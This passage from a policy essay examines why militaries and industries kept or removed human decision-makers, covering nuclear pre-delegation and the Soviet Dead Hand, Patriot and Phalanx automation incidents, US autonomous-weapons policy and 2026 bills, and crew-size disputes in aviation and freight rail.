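Pre-delegation greatly weakened the president's control of nuclear weapons, but people remained in charge of the decision throughout. American leaders gave the decision to generals because an attack might come too fast for the president to respond. Many Americans might have been surprised to learn that the person deciding could be a general rather than the president.

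### The Soviet answer

The Soviet Union worried about the same kind of attack and built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), someone first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

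On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. It resembled pre-delegation, except that a machine triggered the delegation. But the official in the bunker had little information of his own. If he knew only that the system had detected explosions and lost contact with Moscow, he might have found it very hard to refuse to launch.

The evidence for that last human step is weaker than confident descriptions of Perimeter suggest. Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews that former Soviet officers and weapons designers gave after the Cold War, and their accounts differ on how automatic the system was. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it in favor of a crew. That would be the clearest known case of a military refusing to automate launch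 despite a strong reason to do so. But the account rests largely on the memories of people who had worked on a secret system, and it doesn't establish whether the planners rejected full automation on principle or because they didn't trust the sensors.

### What a machine might add to a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons could be useful, which would make refusing to automate it stronger evidence of restraint. It is hard to threaten another nuclear power convincingly with nuclear war, because carrying out the threat would invite one's own destruction. The two countries are like drivers speeding toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, since the computer won't take the consequences into account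 unless someone programs it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea by describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to people in Britain. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin controls the launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that he has switched it on.

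Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway. Each person in the two surveys of the public read one version, but the members of Parliament read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
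| **Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely?** | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 percent in both versions |
| **Did it reduce support for defying the threat?** | Yes | No statistically significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Did it increase fear of an accidental launch?** | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | No statistically significant effect |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. In describing the automated threat, Schwartz and Horowitz had stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let someone override the computer.

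Members of Parliament thought the automated threat was no more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented danger would make it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

The experiment is some evidence that states had something to gain from automatic launch, but the gain is modest and inconsistent across the surveys. In the experiment, Western intelligence also confirms that the system is on, whereas a real leader would have great difficulty convincing an enemy of that. He would also have to accept losing personal control over whether his country survived. Schwartz and Horowitz think this loss might put leaders off, and they strongly advise states against building such systems.

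### Official promises

Hill and Gerras (2024) write that American leaders during the Cold War promised a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons partly to calm public fears. The Biden administration formalized the present American commitment in its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Congress then used Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 to call for keeping a human in the loop. A Senate panel returned to the subject in 2026.

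In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers describes this as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to launch them. The agreement is a statement by two leaders, which is easier to abandon than a treaty.

Russia's position is less clear. Schwartz and Horowitz say that it has made no public pledge of human control, while the Arms Control Association counts it among the states that have. The two sources may differ about how explicit a pledge has to be. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States had already pledged to keep human control, so its vote suggests that a government may accept human control as its own policy and still not want the United Nations to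 supervise it.

### Officers, presidents and the lack of need

Feaver told the senators that the technology to build a launch system with no people in it had existed for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought doing so "foolhardy in the extreme". If so, the United States had a real choice about whether to keep humans in control, which is necessary for its decision to count as a precedent. But a system that engineers can build isn't necessarily trustworthy, and AI Frontiers points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train one on.

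Feaver's own explanation, which doesn't depend on a love of control, is that people bring risks but also chances to reduce them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. When one error could destroy a country, even a small chance that someone like Petrov will catch it is very valuable. In the inequality given earlier, L is so large that people would stay in the decision even if v were zero.

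Officers may well have shared this judgment. Little in these documents suggests that American generals wanted automatic launch. But they fought hardest for custody, readiness and discretion. A general who resists a lock because it might keep him from firing isn't defending human judgment against a machine in the sense that advocates of limits on AI mean.

Civilian distrust explains much more about the locks. It also helps explain why authority rests with one elected person. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* observes that this arrangement takes the launch decision out of military hands. But civilian distrust doesn't explain why the decision stayed with people at all. The lock is a machine meant to stop people from acting on their own judgment. Kennedy gained control by giving his officers less discretion, much as Noble's managers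 hoped to do with their machine tools. A president who feared that a launch crew might refuse a valid order would have had the same reason to replace the crew with a machine, as long as it launched only on his order.

The United States may have kept people in the launch decision partly because it didn't need to remove them. Pre-delegation offered a cheap way to retaliate after the president's death, and missile submarines were hard for an enemy to find and destroy. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Some American strategists disagree. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American Dead Hand because they thought faster, stealthier weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond.

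The United States had less need to automate, which probably explains more of its restraint than officers or civilians would like to admit. But this can't explain all of it if Soviet planners, whose need was greater, really did refuse full automation. ChinaTalk also discusses whether AI might one day make the oceans transparent enough to find submarines. An American president would then face something closer to the Soviet problem, and keeping a person in the launch decision could become much riskier. That unwelcome change could provide better evidence of how much need matters.

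## What armies automated in conventional weapons

American leaders could leave nuclear launch to people partly because they had other ways to ensure they could retaliate. A warship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond and no such alternative. The fictional navy in the earlier example automated its missile defense for this reason, and since 1980 the US Navy has had a gun that can fire without human approval.

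### Ships that fire by themselves

The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that destroys missiles shortly before they would hit its ship. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator switches on an automatic mode in which the gun finds and shoots targets itself. American ships have used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

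A French Exocet missile flies at roughly 300 meters a second, so it covers its last 1.5 kilometers in about five seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice the missile, decide it was hostile and press a button, and the gun would still have to hit it.

Hesitation left the frigate USS Stark undefended in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at it in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet approach but didn't expect an attack from Iraq. They had left the Phalanx on standby and never fired a weapon in defense.

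Automatic fire has its own risks. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and shot at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri but injured nobody. Horowitz says the Navy has used the Phalanx safely for decades, which is accurate only if a safe record can include mistakes like this one.

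The Navy had good reasons to accept that risk. The gun has a short range, and few friendly objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The officers who decide whether to switch on the automatic mode are also aboard, so they bear much of the loss whether the gun fires by mistake or too late.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is a harder case because its missiles reach much farther, into airspace that may contain airliners and friendly jets. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews prepare rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats a contact with a certain speed, height and course. In the cautious settings, a person approves each launch. In the most automatic one, Auto-Special, the system fires at any contact that fits the rules unless someone stops it. The crew can block launches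 with a physical key.

A captain who has written and tested those rules no longer approves each shot, but he still has a good deal of control over what the ship will do, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies.

### The Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It has an automatic mode because a large raid could overwhelm a crew that handled every target by hand. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

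On March 23, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The battery's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so to the crew it looked like a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

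The British inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.
- The crew's training had prepared them to react quickly to generic threats but not to recognize false alarms.
- The battery was working alone, without the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.
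- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

A person decided to fire on the Tornado, but almost all of that person's information came from the machine. In a similar incident with the roles reversed, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar after his aircraft warned him that the radar had locked on to it. The radar turned out to belong to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

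Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody made them ready. On April 2, according to Scharre, a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready in case they were needed. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriots hit an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

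Scharre's later summary, that people were in the loop in both shootdowns, fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. In the F/A-18 shootdown on April 2, a person had to act before the missiles could launch, but he thought he was only preparing to fire. Whether someone counts as "in the loop" again depends on which decision that person approves.

In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings on the Patriot. The system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that batteries received too little information from other sensors. It also criticized the largely automatic way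 of operating, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

The ratio matters because even a very small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose a system recognizes every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would report about eighteen missiles, half of them friendly aircraft. An operator told that the software was right 99.98 percent of the time might trust it completely, and about half the targets he fired on would be friendly.

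The military had already sidelined the Patriot after the second shootdown, and the task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But the Army kept the automatic mode because it still expected missile attacks too fast and too large to handle by hand.

This sequence fits the earlier inequality fairly well. The Army automated to avoid the harm caused by delay, found that the system made more harmful errors than it had assumed, and moved back towards human control. Its officers may have had other reasons to dislike losing control of their weapons, but the three deaths were enough to justify the change.

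### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The US Department of Defense wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target after activation.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a particular aircraft |
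| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can intervene and stop it | A Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, without further action by an operator | A missile that looks for its own target after launch and that nobody can recall |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank possible targets, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator selects which target to attack. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

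All these weapons must meet the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment and pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Operators need to understand what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, unless they are exempt. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition review it. The reviewers check the weapon's legality, the risk to people and things that are not targets, and the training of its operators. They must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon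 quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones. They also cover supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle, as long as the weapons target equipment rather than people. Supervised weapons that protect drones get a similar exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, even though a mine attacks whoever sets it off without anyone's approval.

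So the extra review is lightest where a delay would be most dangerous. The drafters evidently thought that a machine defending a ship needed less scrutiny than one sent to search for targets. But they could also rely on decades of experience with such defenses, so the exemption doesn't show how much the need for speed influenced them.

Horowitz points out that the words "human in the loop" were deliberately left out of the directive, which does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. He extends his reasoning about the radar-seeking missile to future drone aircraft that attack enemy bombers by themselves, arguing that the commander who authorized the mission would have exercised the necessary judgment.

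Like DiNapoli, Horowitz wants officials to stop using the language of loops for conventional weapons. Critics want a firmer standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the 2012 directive's phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group for AI regulation, objected in a letter to the armed services committees that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. This vagueness helps an army that wants to automate, because what counts as "appropriate" can change as the software improves.

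Horowitz also reports that many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and he thinks such myths slowed the adoption of autonomy. This lends some support to the cultural explanation, because if officials held back over a rule that did not exist, something other than the rule restrained them. They may have believed that people should decide whom to kill. But they could also have just been reluctant to get into trouble with the bureaucracy, which is the motive Horowitz emphasizes.

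### The ordered rewrite and the Senate's bill

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, and the Pentagon must then review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Public reporting through early December doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, worried about how a hurried rewrite of the directive would affect American troops. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), a reasonable question given the Patriot's history.

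In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the policy into law by approving a draft of the annual defense policy bill. The draft would write the senior review into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Liang reports that weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would track failures and near misses.

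The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. An official who approves a launch might therefore be approving a target list that software had prepared.

Small Wars Journal described the conventional-weapons provision as a way to stop the Pentagon from eliminating people from the kill chain. Liang's account suggests a looser requirement, which a person on the loop could satisfy, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The draft could still be stricter than the present directive. Horowitz accepts a missile that nobody can overrule after launch, but a law requiring a method of intervention or termination might prohibit it, depending on how lawyers read the law.

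The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary of another Senate bill, comes closer to valuing human control for its own sake. It argues that militaries must keep some decisions human, including nuclear launch, "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". This corresponds to a large v in the earlier inequality. But the argument comes from a civilian politician, and politicians also did more than generals to put locks on nuclear weapons.

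The House passed its own version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Liang describes the version that left the House committee as sparser than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. It required the department to update the directive but left more of the details to officials. It was broader in one respect, since it would have extended the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

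The Senate was slower. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on AI in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The committee's provisions are therefore better evidence of what some legislators wanted than of what binds the armed forces.

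Meanwhile the Pentagon continued to reorganize around autonomous weapons. On September 30 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by October 2027. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

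### Smaller crews

Armed forces also remove people to save money. In the early 2000s the US Navy began a program called optimal manning, which cut the crews of many surface ships. The Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, for a core crew of 40, and relied on automation and workers ashore to do the remaining work. It later added sailors because 40 were too few.

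The U.S. Navy saved less than it appeared to by cutting ship crews. In May 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that maintenance backlogs and operating costs had grown on most types of ship after the cuts. By then the Navy had already restored some of the positions. A company can lose savings in a similar way if it dismisses its maintenance staff and then pays contractors to fix its machines.

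In the summer of 2017, two American destroyers collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died on the USS Fitzgerald in June and ten on the USS John S. McCain in August. The Government Accountability Office told Congress in September that smaller crews had contributed to overwork, and cited a 2014 Navy study in which sailors were on duty 108 hours a week.

The McCain's bridge had touch-screen controls. Shortly before the collision, the crew accidentally switched steering to another station, and the helmsman thought he had lost control of it. The crew then tried to slow the ship but slowed only one of its two propeller shafts, which helped turn it into the path of a tanker. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also criticized the design of the controls and found that the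 crew was tired. The Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles.

The official findings emphasize training and oversight, so they don't prove that crew cuts caused the collisions. Still, they make it hard to argue that command culture protects military jobs. The Navy cut crews when it expected to save money and restored some positions when the cuts hurt its ships. Most of the affected sailors maintained equipment or stood watch and did not decide when to fire weapons, so officers may still guard that decision more closely than the rest of the crew's work.

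### The last few hundred meters in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives armies a different reason to adopt autonomy. A pilot flies a small attack drone over a radio link, using video from its camera. Jamming can break the link, and so can a hill or a building as the drone descends towards its target. The pilot often loses control in the last few hundred meters, when accuracy matters most.

Final guidance lets a drone keep steering toward its target after it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows the image of the vehicle and steers into it. The pilot can't call the drone back once the link is lost, but a person has chosen the target. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone would be semi-autonomous, like many ordinary guided missiles.

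Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit that needs nearly seven drones per hit on average at a 15 percent success rate would need between one and two at 75 percent, saving both drones and the time of scarce pilots.

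Ukraine is short of soldiers. Its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million men who had avoided the draft. A commander with too few people has reason to want one pilot to do the work of several. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit whose software let three people run an attack with several drones, a job that would otherwise have needed nine people.

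The technology spread more slowly than one might expect from these incentives. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry made nearly two million drones of all kinds. Larger orders followed, and in July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

Both sides also found a way to resist jamming that keeps the pilot in control. They fly drones that unroll a thin fiber-optic cable behind them, which carries the video and commands without radio. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, but soldiers use it because it works. They seem to choose between the pilot and software for the final seconds according to which is more likely to hit the target. The spread of final guidance therefore doesn't show whether Ukrainian commanders want machines to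 choose whom to kill or would refuse to let them.

### When a human approver makes things worse

Some officers and scholars think that requiring a person to approve each shot from a fast weapon can put the weapon's own side in more danger. In 2021 General John Murray, who then led the US Army's modernization command, asked cadets and officers at West Point whether a person facing a drone swarm could make a hundred decisions about what to shoot, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary. If a hundred drones arrive over two minutes and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, he can approve only 24. The other 76 drones get through unless he approves shots in groups or lets the machine fire without approval.

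Horowitz adds that American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. A rule requiring human approval for each target could make a weapon useless once the enemy jammed its link, which would give the enemy a reason to jam everything it could.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army, argued that people are bad at watching an automatic system for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. They lose the habit of making the decision themselves and have little to do until they suddenly have to act. The reviewer is then slow and poorly informed, but commanders may take more risks because they believe he is a safeguard. In September 2026, witnesses before Congress warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military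 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

People can also overrule a machine that is right, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But the case against requiring human approval is strongest for incoming missiles and drones, where hesitation can kill the crew. It is much weaker for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, because an officer with an hour to check the address can find information that the software doesn't have.

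Hawley's evidence doesn't necessarily favor removing the person. The Patriot task force looked at the same failures and recommended giving operators more to do. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, so developers should have to demonstrate oversight before they win a contract. It also recommends treating fully autonomous attacks as exceptions for particular missions. The disagreement is partly about cost. Better displays and longer training might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003, but a better display can't extend the five seconds a sailor has.

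### Which decisions stayed human

In these cases people still decided whether to start an attack, whether to switch on an automatic mode and what limits to set on it. They usually also chose the target when they had time and a working link. They no longer approved individual shots at incoming missiles or controlled a drone over its last few hundred meters.

Command culture explains little about which weapons select their own targets, because the same navy lets a Phalanx do so but has officers select the targets of its cruise missiles. Culture may explain more about how carefully people use an automatic mode. Scharre thought that Aegis crews understood their system's automation and prepared for it much better than the Patriot crews of 2003 did. But the Aegis crews also had more training and knew their own ships, so culture is not the only possible cause.

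Law doesn't explain the division well either. American policy requires judgment and accountability for every weapon, but it permits machines to select targets and exempts many defensive systems from senior review. The laws of war may do more to keep people involved in decisions about individual human targets, because somebody has to judge whether someone is a soldier, a civilian or trying to surrender. Software is also unreliable at making that judgment, so it's hard to say whether law or unreliability is keeping armies from automating it.

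Tempo best explains where armies stopped requiring human approval to fire, if the term covers lost radio links as well as too little time to decide. Reliability best explains where they kept that requirement, and why the Army reduced the Patriot's automation after it killed friendly airmen. The two explanations are hard to separate at sea, because an incoming missile is both very fast and fairly easy to recognize.

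A better test of command culture would be a decision that isn't urgent and that a machine makes reliably. If officers still insisted on making it themselves, they would be choosing control over an easy saving. The closest example is the Army's targeting work with Maven, where software took over most of the staff work and commanders kept the final decision. But one commander's approval costs very little compared with the salaries of two thousand support staff, so the Army gave up almost no savings by keeping it.

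## What firms did when machines could take over decisions

Keeping a commander's approval of Maven's targets cost the Army very little, but an airline that puts a third person in every cockpit pays thousands of extra salaries. Airlines are therefore a harder test of whether an organization keeps people when machines can do their work. Freight railroads, stockbrokers and health insurers have faced similar choices, and they also stood to save money. The four industries differed in who bore the consequences of mistakes, who resisted the change and what rule resulted.

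### The third person in the cockpit

In the 1950s an airliner on a long ocean flight might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios let the pilots do the radio operator's work. In the 1960s and 1970s, Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator. Airlines kept the flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems, for longer.

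The chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) shows how much of this depended on unions and regulators. In 1947 the pilots' union and the flight engineers asked the government to require a third crew member. The airlines' association and every manufacturer except Lockheed objected. The next year the Civil Aeronautics Board sided with the unions and required a flight engineer on any airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. American airlines therefore flew their first big jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, with three people in the cockpit. According to the chronology, the military versions of these jets had no third position.

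In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload and approved the DC-9 for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two in 1967. But United's pilots wanted a third person in the 737, and in 1970 arbitrators gave them one for the length of the next union contract. Three other airlines followed. A different arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two pilots because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company removed the third crew member, and a presidential board ended the dispute two years later by getting both sides to accept two. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United kept flying the 737 with three until 1981.

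For more than a decade, American airlines flew the same aircraft under the same federal rule with crews of different sizes, mostly because of union contracts. This is good evidence that organized workers can keep a person in a job, at least for a while, after the regulator stops requiring one.

In 1980 the FAA approved a larger DC-9 to be flown by two pilots, and the pilots' union objected. President Reagan appointed a three-man task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union. The agreement averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, led the task force. The other members were the chief of aircraft operations at a NASA research center and a serving Air Force general.

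The union argued that a third crew member could watch for other aircraft, take over work when the pilots were overloaded, and help if one of them fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the work, and that a bored third person could distract the other two. The accident record favored the airlines, but not decisively. In 1980, scheduled airlines flew more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident, 42 percent of them on planes with two-person crews. Boeing calculated that jets with two crew members had the better safety record. An author at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents using the official findings on their causes, and got the opposite result.

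McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously from their own analysis that crews of two were at least as safe as crews of three. They thought airlines should protect pilots from distractions, such as problems in the passenger cabin, instead of adding a crew member to help handle them. They noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. The officers in Lushenko's survey may have preferred shared control partly because they were used to it.

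The task force rejected the idea that airlines cared only about profit, but its reasoning was largely commercial. An airline that removed someone it needed would have crashes, and crashes would drive away passengers. This argument should work well in aviation, because crashes are easy to trace. The airlines were careful about removing the flight engineer, but it is hard to know whether they would have been as careful on their own, since the FAA required manufacturers to show that a smaller crew could cope.

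### One pilot at the controls

The next way to save money would be to remove the second pilot. *Going It Alone* (Werfelman, 2018) quotes an Airbus training executive as saying that moving to one pilot would probably be the "next logical step". In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year. In the same research, 54 percent of people surveyed said they would be unlikely to board one, so airlines would also have to persuade customers.

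The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots. In the more modest one, two pilots are aboard, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In the second, a single pilot flies the whole route. Either would have to be at least as safe as current two-pilot flights.

In June 2025 the agency concluded that, with current airliner cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate this even for the modest version. A lone pilot might become ill or drowsy without anyone noticing, would have nobody to check his work, and would need to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency might be groggy for some time, a condition called sleep inertia.

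EASA has not ruled out airline flights with one pilot in the cockpit. It first wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to prove it on flights with two pilots. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also considers the plan only temporarily stalled. EASA gave only technical reasons for the pause, but *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), in the trade publication AFM, linked it to strong opposition from unions. The article also predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

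Pilots' unions make their own safety argument. A white paper on the website Cleared to Dream estimates that 99.9994 percent of malfunctions in which pilots intervene don't lead to an accident, and it credits this to crews of at least two pilots. The figure can't show how much the second pilot contributed without a comparison with similar malfunctions handled by one pilot.

### The second person on a freight train

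American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Railroads have since installed positive train control, which brakes a train automatically to prevent some kinds of collision and derailment, and several want to run trains with only an engineer aboard.

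For years, union contracts kept the biggest railroads from running one-person trains, though no federal rule did. In 2014 members of the conductors' union voted down a deal that would have let BNSF run them on lines with automatic braking.

The campaign for a federal rule began after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A federal court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums.

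The agency tried again and finished *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* in April 2024. The rule requires two-person crews by default, with exceptions. Smaller railroads may keep one-person operations that they had already run for two years, and may start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials, as long as they notify the agency and take precautions. One precaution is an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer doesn't respond. The largest railroads need the agency's approval for one-person crews, and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two.

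Railroads and their trade associations sued. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The ruling includes the evidence on both sides.

The agency had no statistics comparing the two kinds of crew. It relied on studies of how engineers and conductors work together, and on a list of eight safety tasks that positive train control doesn't perform. It noted that some trains had grown to nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. It also received about 13,500 public comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor. One former engineer described sounding his horn and bell at a small child on the track. The child didn't move, so his conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child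 away.

Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, pointed out that the agency could not name an accident caused by having one person aboard instead of two. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The agency also had not connected the rise in human error to small crews. This objection is strong because the largest railroads all ran their main-line trains with at least two people, so many of the accidents attributed to human error probably involved crews that already met the new standard.

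Judge Robin Rosenbaum answered for the majority that major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and that the agency didn't have to wait for enough of them to produce statistics. The same lack of data had led the agency to reject a rule in 2019 and to adopt one in 2024. The change was mainly in who had the burden of proof, which can decide the outcome when accidents are too rare to measure. In 2019 railroads could cut crews unless somebody showed it was dangerous, but the largest ones must now show it is safe. EASA also put the burden of proof on those who wanted a smaller crew.

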